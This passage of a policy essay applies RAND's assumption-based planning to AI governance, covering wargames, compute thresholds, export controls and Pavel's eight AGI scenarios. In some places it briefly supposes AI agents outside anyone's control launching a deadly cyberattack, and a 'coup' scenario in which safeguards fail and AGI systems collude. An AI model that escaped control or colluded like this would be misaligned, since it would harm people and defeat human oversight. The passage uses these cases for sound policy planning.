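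This joint world would be the government's seventh. To stay within the limit of six, the government could postpone the world in which models keep learning while people use them, which had the lowest risk score.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

Officials can also act out a world, as they do in RAND's "Day After AGI" games, which simulate a crisis involving artificial general intelligence or something close to it. According to *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND researchers used earlier "The Day After" exercises to study the spread of nuclear weapons, then adapted them to attacks on information systems, with a scenario about a conflict with Iran.

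*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the AI games. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the runs it describes, the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what the president should do. In a second turn, the crisis changes unexpectedly, usually for the worse. Observers record which judgments the decisions depended on, and which capabilities and prepared plans the players wished they had.

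RAND intends each scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. The players therefore have to deal with the emergency and also judge from it where AI is heading. Smith and colleagues rehearse such incidents because they think the United States is more likely to develop its AI policy in response to particular incidents than in advance.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one game. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for direct support because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI.

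The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They also debated what was holding AI companies back. Many favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed mainly over what it would mean to be first. Those who thought the first country to build general AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. How much time the players thought they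 had also depended on how they defined general AI.

These disagreements are about assumptions, so the game helped to identify assumptions as well as to explore what happens when they fail. For example, a plan to win the race depends on the lead lasting, and the players could not agree on whether it would. Six runs can show that experienced people disagree about such an assumption, but not who is right or whether the responses they favoured would work.

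RAND's other games show how much the response to a crisis depends on knowing its cause. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learn only in the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Until then, some of their possible responses conflict. The players think that if China is responsible, the United States should prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait, but that if AI agents are, it needs China's help to contain them.

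The written description of the world in December 2028 gives the cause at the start. A game based on it could instead open with a blackout and no evidence that AI was involved, then reveal the university's model to the players in the second turn.

RAND has run hundreds of games in this format, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven, who works on the project, earlier counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten games with 119 participants, in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' first priority was better biological surveillance, which would also help against a natural virus. One question that divided them was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and a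 government that supervises models has already taken a position on it.

### Scenario scrutiny

ABP does not involve describing a world in which the plan's assumptions hold. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, proposes a test that starts with such a world. It challenges anyone with an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, something is wrong with the policy, but success shows only that it meets a minimum standard, much as a builder's blueprint is a reason to consider a bid but not to accept it.

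While writing, the author keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. An international agreement may look stable only because the author forgot that countries would look for ways to escape it. Readers then test the optimistic premises with questions such as "What if AI systems are much harder to control than expected?" and "What if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, and China has time to build its own supply of chips?" Each answer describes what happens to the policy when one premise is removed, so it is a small world in RAND's sense.

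The AI Futures Project found a gap in its plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. When it wrote the story, it realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. It then added an earlier part to the story, in which an urgent programme develops that technology. This also changed what the group thought governments should do now.

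Suppose the government writes the story in which the compute-threshold rule succeeds. In 2028 a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors discover that it can shut down a power grid. The next event is hard to write, because the government has decided which models to supervise but not whether inspectors can forbid a model's release. The company also has a reason to distil the model into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Both problems can arise before any of the seven premises has failed.

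One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected to the assumption that governments follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs and shifting export controls. The post allows for people who act against their interests, provided the scenario's author explains why. But an author who can't predict such behaviour may need more than one version of the story.

A detailed story can also make its author too confident. Psychologists have found that people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them (the simulation heuristic), and the AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario may have this effect. RAND's worlds carry the same risk, especially since their writers treat the failure as certain. Before spending money on the world of December 2028, the government should return to the probability it estimated before anyone wrote about the university's model, and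 change that estimate only if it has new evidence.

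## Shaping and hedging actions, and when to take them

Once the government knows which premises could fail and what a failure would look like, it can look for shaping actions, which make a premise more likely to hold (step 4 of ABP), and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure (step 5).

To find shaping actions, planners ask whether they would regret an assumption's failure, how much control they have over it, and how they could use that control. People can disagree even about the first question. At the Army 21 workshop, each group had to decide whether its imagined world was desirable, which Dewar and colleagues report was not always easy. Officials could also disagree about whether to regret a drop in the compute needed to train AI. It would put dangerous models below the compute-threshold rule's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but also let hospitals and universities train useful ones.

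Planners also have more control over some assumptions than others. Workshop participants saw an obvious way to protect the Army's long-range weapons, which was to fund enough research into countermeasures and ways to defeat them, but they found little the Army could do to keep the United States acting as the world's policeman. Similarly, a government has more influence over AI chips, which come from a few factories, than over ideas for training models cheaply.

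To find hedging actions, planners imagine a world in which the assumption has failed, work out how they would respond, and pick out the parts of the response they would have to do in advance. In the imagined world of December 2028, for example, the government would want to test the altered model on a simulated power grid within days. The test can wait until the model exists, but the government would have to hire and train the testers before then.

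### What Shell did about the price of oil

Shell, the oil company that watched for Soviet reformers, took both kinds of action. One of its assumptions was that oil prices would stay high. If prices collapsed, all oil companies would suffer about equally, and Shell would have to sell its petrol for less unless it offered something its competitors couldn't. So it began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price.

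Dewar and colleagues call this research a shaping action. The label fits the assumption that Shell's petrol will sell for a high price. But the research could not keep up the price of crude oil, so for the assumption that oil will stay expensive, it was closer to a hedge. If planners can't agree whether an action is shaping or hedging, they may have combined two assumptions into one.

Shell's response to the threat of cheap Soviet gas was more clearly a hedge. It made an extra effort to cut the cost of the Troll gas platform, which made the project less dependent on the price of gas but did nothing to keep that price high. It also avoided overinvesting in new oil fields and, unlike some of its rivals, did not pay premium prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

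Shell also questioned whether oil prices would ever settle down, and imagined a market in which companies traded oil like any other commodity. A trading system generally takes years to design. Shell started early enough to have one running when the price collapsed.

These hedges look wise partly because prices did fall. If oil had stayed expensive, Shell might have regretted leaving the new fields to its rivals. The cheaper platform, though, would have been worth having at any gas price. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) calls such measures "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that are useful without a confident forecast of AI progress. It summarises a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research, who agreed more on the value of such actions than on when powerful AI would arrive.

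### Actions for the compute-threshold rule

Each premise of the rule suggests different actions:

| Premise, to December 2030 | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make a published model dangerous within the limit | Make developers test how easily others could retrain a model before they publish it | Help power companies prepare for attackers who have such a model |
| Nobody can train a dangerous model from scratch within the limit | Discourage the publication of much cheaper training methods | Add a second trigger for supervision, based on capability or company size |
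| Nobody can distil a dangerous model within the limit | Limit bulk access to the answers of the strongest models | Build up the capacity to test small models |
| No model below the threshold becomes dangerous with 1,000 times the usual inference compute | Make cloud companies check customers who run one model on thousands of chips | Agree with cloud companies on how to suspend such a customer |
| No more than 200 models exceed the threshold | None worth taking | Train reserve inspectors and approve outside auditors |
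| Nobody completes a run above the threshold in secret | Control chip exports and require reports of large training runs | Keep records of chip sales for investigators to search |
| Training stops before people use a model | Require developers to fix a version for inspection | Draft rules for repeated inspections |

The government has no good shaping action for the limit of 200 models, because it would have to discourage companies from building models that may be safe. A legal power to revise the threshold is not in the table because it would help with several of the failures.

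### Export controls, reporting and limits on distillation

Export controls can make it harder for a foreign developer to train a large model in secret, but their record is mixed. They slowed DeepSeek without stopping it, and in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

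Even well-enforced controls protect only some of the premises. A government has some chance of noticing the 64,000 chips needed for a secret run above the threshold. But in the December 2028 scenario, a dangerous model takes only 1,300 chips, and its developers may be in the government's own country.

Compulsory reporting covers domestic developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, that would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer who wants to hide a run won't report it, but inspectors could compare the reports with chip sales and electricity use, and failing to report a run would itself be an offence.

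Many safety advocates think reporting alone is too weak. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and called for mandatory independent audits. Their argument is about making models safe, which is a bigger task than finding out who is training them.

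Reporting rules can also take a long time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Reportable training runs should be easier to define, since officials can set a numerical threshold for a large run.

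To limit distillation, a developer can restrict how many answers each customer buys or hide the model's reasoning. Both measures inconvenience honest customers, and an imitator can spread its purchases over many accounts. They also do nothing about models that anyone can already download, which trail the best closed models so closely that even stopping distillation completely might give the government only a few more months. The delay could be longer if developers of downloadable models have kept up partly by distilling closed ones, because they would then slow down too.

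### Supervising models that the threshold misses

A second trigger, such as company size, would keep some supervision in place after the FLOP count stopped working. In the version of the FRONTIER Act that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes, a "large" developer has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, went further by adding a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer.

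A trigger based on developer size would cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, because Anthropic is a large developer. It would not cover the university in the December 2028 scenario. If a bill covers only developers that meet both the size test and the FLOP test, the size test adds no protection against models trained below the FLOP threshold, so it has to apply on its own to work as a hedge.

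The Federation of American Scientists prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, such as automate research or work independently for long periods. Such thresholds would cover the university in principle. But the university did not know its model was dangerous, so they would work only if somebody tested models from developers who saw no reason to ask for a test.

Testing therefore needs people and equipment before the trigger can have any effect. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

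As a rough calculation, suppose the government has six teams and each takes two months per model, so they can test 36 models a year. If Epoch AI's projection holds, developers will train about 26 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 and about 50 in 2028. The teams would then fall behind in 2028 even if they tested only models above that threshold.

Three proposals in Congress differ on who should evaluate AI developers. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Private organisations can probably hire faster than the government, but they may be reluctant to fail a developer whose business they want to keep. The government would therefore need enough expertise of its own to check their work.

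### The power to change the rule

The compute-threshold rule has no procedure for revising its threshold. An agency with the power to revise it could do so within months, whereas a legislature would have to pass a new law. One model is the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. A statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as built to adapt as the technology changes.

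The same flexibility could weaken the rule, because an agency under pressure from industry could raise the threshold as easily as lower it. A legislature could guard against this by letting the agency lower the threshold on its own but requiring a vote to raise it.

The power to stop a dangerous model is more controversial. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to block than they are now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (according to Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

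The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) bases emergency orders on an imminent "catastrophic risk". A model can pose such a risk by giving help with a cyber weapon that is "not otherwise publicly available". In the world of December 2028, thousands of people have already downloaded a model that can attack a grid, so the developer of a second such model could argue that it offers nothing new and falls outside this part of the definition. The definition also covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it might still apply to the second model.

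State laws are a hedge against a badly chosen federal threshold, because states can try different triggers. An earlier draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have removed this hedge for three years by overriding state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three newer proposals overrides stronger state laws. Companies reasonably complain, however, that this hedge makes them comply with many different rules.

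### Preparing for a model that anyone can download

If a dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, the government has to protect whatever the model could be used to attack. Power companies could keep control systems off the internet, store spare equipment and practise running the grid by hand. The Federation of American Scientists recommends contingency planning for misuse by groups other than states and for the rapid spread of AI into sensitive areas. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

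Suppose these preparations cost 200 million dollars and would prevent 5 billion dollars of damage in a successful attack. The government puts the chance that someone can make a published model dangerous at 77 percent, and the chance that this leads to a successful attack by the end of 2030 at 10 percent. The expected saving is 0.77 × 0.10 × 5 billion dollars, or 385 million, so the preparations are worth the money. If the second probability were 4 percent, the expected saving would be 154 million, and on these figures the preparations would cost more than they saved. But they would also help against human hackers and storms, which the calculation leaves out.

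### RAND's warning-time logic

Few organisations can take every useful action at once. Dewar and colleagues narrow the choice by asking how soon the assumption may fail, how well planners can foresee the failure, and how long the action takes to have an effect.

Planners ask whether they will get warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If so, they can wait for the signpost; otherwise, they should consider acting now.

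If an assumption will fail without warning, planners can wait for the failure itself if they could still complete the action quickly enough afterward. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

The table applies the test to four of the government's actions, one for each possible outcome. The times that the actions take are illustrative.

| Action | Warning | Time before failure | Time the action takes | Decision |
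|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit more inspectors | The hundredth model above the threshold | About a year | 9 months | Wait for the signpost |
| Prepare power companies for a dangerous published model | A closed model passes a test on a simulated grid | About 4 months | 2 years | Act now |
| Suspend a cloud customer who makes a small model dangerous with extra inference | None | None | A few days | Wait for the failure |
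| Collect the chip records needed to trace a secret run | None | None | Several years of sales | Act now |

The third decision is right only if cloud companies have already agreed to suspend customers and know whom to call. Many actions have a slow part, such as reaching these agreements, which planners should do early, and a fast part that can wait.

Dewar and colleagues think most shaping actions should start immediately. An army that depends on a particular technology can't wait until an enemy has a countermeasure to start working on a response. They allow exceptions. For example, opening diplomatic relations with Latvia to help break up the Soviet Union might have been counterproductive before the Soviet empire showed serious signs of weakness.

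Budgets can delay even urgent actions. When RAND wrote its 1993 report, the Army's planning did not affect the budget for the next two years, so the earliest action planners could take was to put money into the programme for the third year.

### An 18-month wait

The SAFE AI Act shows why a government may have to act before it sees a signpost. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but say its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

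AI could become much cheaper to use in that time. Epoch AI's estimate is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Over a year and a half, that comes to

13^1.5 ≈ 47

Suppose that running an AI model long enough to plan an attack on a power grid costs 470,000 dollars today, and that the government would consider the danger widespread at 10,000 dollars. The price would fall to that level in 18 months. If the government chose 100,000 dollars as its signpost, the warning would come after about seven months and leave less than 11 months to prepare. If a law passed on the day of the warning and took effect 18 months later, the price would by then be about 2,100 dollars.

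To have the law working in time, the government would have needed to set its signpost at $470,000, which is 47 times the dangerous price and equal to today's price. If the law also took nine months to pass, as SB 53 did, the signpost would have had to be at about $3.2 million, a price reached nine months ago.

This price is for using a model, not for training one, so a 47-fold fall doesn't mean that a dangerous model will take a forty-seventh of the training compute. It matters most for the premise about inference, because an attacker could afford much more of it. The premise about training from scratch depends on the separate estimates of training efficiency:

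| Quantity that falls | Yearly fall | Fall in 18 months | Fall in 27 months, with nine to pass the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of using a fixed capability (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 47-fold | 320-fold |
| Compute to train a fixed capability (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 32-fold | 180-fold |
| Compute to train a fixed capability (Tadepalli) | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |

If Congress started work on a replacement for the threshold today, then at the middle rate, any dangerous model that now takes less than about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, about 36 times the compute of the largest known training run, would take less than 10²⁶ before the replacement took effect. At the lowest rate the figure is about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still more than the largest known run. The disagreement between the estimates therefore matters much more for predicting when the rule will fail than for deciding whether to start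 replacing it.

Recent events in Congress suggest that nine months is optimistic. According to LawAI, Trahan decided to support a federal bill after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. If the SAFE AI Act became law today, most of its measures would start in June 2028, 26 months after Anthropic's announcement.

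A government could choose an earlier signpost, but early signposts tend to be noisier, and legislators may not act on a weak one. It could also split the action, with the legislature funding the testers now and giving an agency the power to replace the threshold when a named signpost appears. If the agency then needed three months, the price of using a given capability would fall by a little less than half in that time. Because the delay is short, the signpost could be much closer to the danger and therefore much clearer.

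The case for acting early is weaker when the action is hard to reverse. A government that hires too many testers can move them to other work, but a ban on publishing training methods could drive researchers abroad, and they might not return. Chorev and Predd argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that some ideas that look unnecessary today will look urgent and obvious in hindsight. Others will still look unnecessary, so it makes sense to begin with the cheap ones.

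### When a hedge invites the attack

A hedging action can undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone who meets a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away is a natural hedge, since it gives a head start if the animal attacks, but it may provoke the attack.

AI policy has the same problem. Suppose the United States tries to prevent a dangerous race by reaching an understanding with China, and hedges against failure by giving its own AI companies emergency support. China may conclude that the Americans are preparing to break away and start racing too. Players in the Two Moonshots game had to weigh this risk. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, some options that might help American AI development could also undermine stability between the two countries in a crisis.

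A domestic hedge can backfire as well. If the law lowers the threshold as soon as a developer reports a leading model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, developers have a reason not to report such models. The hedge would then weaken the reporting that the government relies on to find training runs. A signpost based on audits or the government's own tests would be safer.

RAND suggests preparing the hedge in complete secrecy or waiting until the shaping action is clearly failing. Secrecy is difficult for a government that needs to pass a public law, and a secret programme might alarm a rival who discovered it more than an open one would. Waiting works only if the hedge can be put in place quickly, so planners sometimes have no good choice.

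### AGI Rideout

RAND has also proposed a national strategy made up mostly of hedges. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), driven by the belief that the first country to build it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards.

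They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first in a crisis. Similarly, a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough in AI has less reason to sabotage the rival's data centres.

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, praises the strategy for rejecting a chain of fragile assumptions. A plan to win the race assumes that the United States will finish first, that the benefits will come quickly and last, that rivals won't attack beforehand, and that society will cope with the disruption. Because the plan depends on all of these assumptions, it can be unlikely to work even if each one is probably right.

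The same post questions whether Rideout is "relatively low-cost". It describes a strategy that includes protecting and dispersing infrastructure, building duplicates, and creating new bodies such as a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. Scattered data centres may use compute less efficiently, and engineers who work on protection can't work on better models. The post doesn't estimate these costs, so it shows only that the claim needs more support.

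Rideout has load-bearing assumptions of its own. One is that a country that falls behind can recover. The post argues that AI might improve itself so quickly that a rival's lead would keep growing, and surviving the transition would only postpone defeat. Another is that intelligence agencies can spot dangerous military uses of AI early enough to counter them, even though Rideout also assumes that they probably can't tell when a rival is close to AGI. These assumptions conflict less than the post suggests, since a new weapon usually has to be tested outside the laboratory. A third is that China will see the protective measures as defensive. The post warns that China could see them as preparation for a breakout, as in the wild animal problem.

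Other RAND researchers put more weight on shaping. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two countries, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses game theory to explore the race and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or the spread of powerful AI, could create conditions for cooperation. If cooperation is possible, relying mostly on hedges gives up some of the chance to prevent the crisis.

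Rideout aims to work whatever course AI takes, and it comes closest when its measures are useful in every future, as a well-protected power grid would be. Dispersing data centres has a weaker case, because it is expensive if no attack comes and may not help if a rival's AI improves too fast for anyone to catch up.

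## What the method has achieved, and how it compares with the alternatives

AGI Rideout proposes a set of actions without specifying the future they are for. An earlier RAND report, published by Pavel and colleagues in 2025, describes eight scenarios of how AGI could change the balance of power between countries, but leaves the actions to the reader. They wrote that they were inspired by ABP, so their report is a good place to see how much of the method carries over to AI.

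### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues first reviewed academic work on AI and geopolitics, and added statements from industry, journalists and technologists because the subject has little theory. They drafted scenarios and then interviewed 26 people, mainly AI experts but also geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The interviewers presented the drafts and asked which outcome was most likely, which was preferable, and what other scenarios policymakers should consider. They then revised the drafts into the final eight scenarios.

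The scenarios fill a grid. One axis is whether several actors race to develop AGI or one actor leads. The other is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a response.

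A discussion of key assumptions follows each story. The technical premises vary a good deal:

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | Main technical premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | United States | Developers can make AGI reliable, and it favours neither attack nor defence |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries | AGI takes as many resources as advanced AI does today |
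| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Neither side | AGI is cheap and easy to build |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Nobody, because a treaty restricts development | AGI stays expensive or difficult to build |
| The New '90s | One leader | United States | AI favours attack, and rivals stay more than a year behind |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | China | AGI gives rulers loyal and truthful advice |
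| The AGI Coup | One leader | The AGI systems | Safeguards fail, and AGI systems collude |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | Nobody, because of conflict | A country can stop a rival's progress by controlling key parts of the AI supply chain |

The scenarios make different assumptions about the cost of AGI. In "Cold War 2", only large companies and states can afford it, so the United States and China pull ahead. "The Corked Bottle" also assumes that AGI is expensive, but there countries sign a treaty restricting it after an AI accident. The treaty keeps AGI away from non-state groups partly because they couldn't easily build it anyway. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap, and neither states nor leading companies can stop others from catching up. A diplomat drafting a treaty for the world of "The Corked Bottle" should therefore find out how fast costs are falling before working on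 the text.

Comparing these scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of cost, however, because "The Wild Frontier" changes several premises at once. Export controls fail, new producers learn to make advanced chips, and powerful models spread because developers publish them or thieves steal the weights. A planner who watched only the cost of training would miss the spread of published and stolen models.

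### How the report measures up against the five steps

The report does best on the first step. Pavel and colleagues state many assumptions openly and question some of them. For example, they say it is unclear whether a technical lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, since a country that follows quickly might get the same benefits. But they leave at least one important premise unexamined. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI solves an old problem of dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear, because AGI systems are "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". That is a strong technical assumption, and "The AGI Coup" assumes the opposite.

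The second step is mostly missing. The scenarios have no dates and do not test a particular plan, so a reader can't tell which assumptions are load-bearing for a decision or vulnerable within a given time horizon. Pavel and colleagues leave readers to judge how plausible the assumptions are. They do build one world in ABP's sense. The first scenario assumes that developers can make AGI reliable, and "The AGI Coup" explores what happens if they can't. The other scenarios are based more on the grid.

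Pavel and colleagues write that they used ABP to "tease out important signposts", but they don't list any. No scenario includes an event to watch for, a threshold or an organisation responsible for monitoring. The closest example is in "The Corked Bottle", where countries watch for scientific breakthroughs or sudden changes in economic growth and infrastructure as signs of treaty violations. These would be unreliable signposts, because a breakthrough could equally come from permitted AI or from human scientists.

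A planner could better distinguish "Cold War 2" from "The Wild Frontier" by tracking how far the best model from a developer that spends less than a billion dollars a year trails the leading models. A lag that shrank from a year to three months would favour "The Wild Frontier". RAND's 2026 forecasting review went further than the scenarios by naming two triggers for reconsidering plans.

In the report, Pavel and colleagues don't attempt the last two steps. They say they offer no specific policy recommendations, but they draw three implications for policymakers in their conclusion: investing in American leadership in AI research and talent, building alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and developing safety and alignment protocols. They think the third may be necessary whatever happens between countries, which would make it a no-regrets action.

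The first implication is less secure. Pavel and colleagues justify it by saying that several favourable scenarios depend on leadership. But they built those scenarios on the assumption that leadership brings an advantage, after saying it was unclear whether it does. An ABP user would have marked that assumption as load-bearing and asked what the United States should do if fast followers gain just as much.

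Pavel and colleagues also assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative. This is reasonable for a report about AGI's effects, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS on competition between the United States and China, likewise sets aside whether or when AGI will emerge. But the assumption limits what a planner can learn from the eight scenarios. Development halts in two of them, once because of a treaty and once because of conflict, and in none because the technology stalls. A government that used only these scenarios would have no scenario in which the paradigm premise fails for lack of progress.

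Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are not exhaustive, that their assumptions may prove false, and that interviewing mostly AI experts may have overemphasised technical factors and passed on the experts' blind spots. The interview questions may have made the blind spots worse. People who saw the draft scenarios first were likely to think along the same lines, and the interviewers did not ask which technical beliefs could fail. In RAND's exercise for Army 21, by contrast, the experts wrote their own questions before they saw anyone else's.

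ABP is therefore best described as an inspiration for the report, which is a set of scenarios with unusually clear assumptions. A planner could use the report as input for ABP.

### The evidence that ABP works

In 1993, Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Even following a plan for years wouldn't prove it unless somebody carried out a competing plan alongside it, because nobody could otherwise tell how the organisation would have fared without the method. They proposed a more modest test, whether planners find the method useful, and judged that ABP had passed it in the Army. The Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used ABP, and its equipment and intelligence planners were studying it. They thought it was too early to judge how useful ABP was outside the Army.

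This is a weak test, because trend-based planning might have passed it too. The Army had been using that method, and a method can please its users just by making them feel thorough. Scenario Plus' *Book Review*, an enthusiastic review of Dewar's 2002 book, mentions a client who found the book better than many days of management consultancy, but praise for the book is little evidence about the plans that came afterwards.

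Dewar acknowledges in *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning* that surprises that never happen are hard to count, so he offers indirect evidence by describing assumptions that ABP uncovered. In late 2000, RAND's researchers noticed that a manufacturing company seemed to have assumed in its plans that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, but agreed that it would be prudent to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar concludes that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

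His other example, from 1987, is the Army's unstated assumption about its long-range weapons. After RAND's researchers pointed it out, the Army changed its doctrine to state why the American lead in such weapons mattered. The assumption then held, and by 2002 it looked more secure.

In both stories, people using a method found an assumption that competent planners had missed. The stories don't show that either organisation did better as a result, because the company ran out of time and the Army never lost its lead. Dewar says a typical application finds at least one or two such assumptions, but it would help to know how many the planners would have found on their own, given another day on the plan.

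Dewar is unusually open about the method's limits. At a 1995 Air Force symposium on planning methods, his was the only presentation to discuss weaknesses, and he considers it irresponsible for developers to leave that to others. Dewar (2002), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, calls the method's niche relatively narrow. He leaves out the world in which every assumption holds because he thinks it would distract planners from the uncertainties, so the method is not useful for planning from scratch. He also expects ABP to find little of interest in stable times, when plans rest on fewer doubtful assumptions.

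Dewar and colleagues name another limit, which is that the method is strongly averse to risk. Planners use it to look for everything that could go wrong, which suits an army better than a company that must take risks to grow. This matters for AI policy because a list of threats to the compute-threshold rule leaves out the drawbacks of a stricter rule. A government that lowered the threshold every time it found a new threat could end up supervising hospitals that train models to read scans, because the five steps include no test for when to stop lowering it.

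### The counterterrorism workshops

RAND has also tried ABP on counterterrorism strategy, a contentious subject. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues (2008) ask whether the method can help groups in conflict debate rival strategies more systematically, and report on two sets of workshops that put the idea into practice. They note that strong emotions and deep uncertainty make such strategies hard for both experts and the public to assess.

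ABP normally tests a single plan, so using it to compare several is a significant extension. In AI policy, for example, one group might want to supervise models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while another wants to supervise any company that spends more than a billion dollars on AI. If each group lists its assumptions, they may find that the first proposal depends on dangerous models staying above the compute threshold, while the second depends on small developers staying harmless. Cheaper training threatens both proposals, but a large company's efficient model threatens only the first. Evidence can then help the groups discuss who is likely to build such a model, instead of arguing about whether regulation stifles innovation.

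Workshops like these can show at best that people disagree more clearly or that some of them change their minds. They are not evidence that the strategy a group prefers would stop more attacks. Dewar also co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent evaluation.

### Independent assessments

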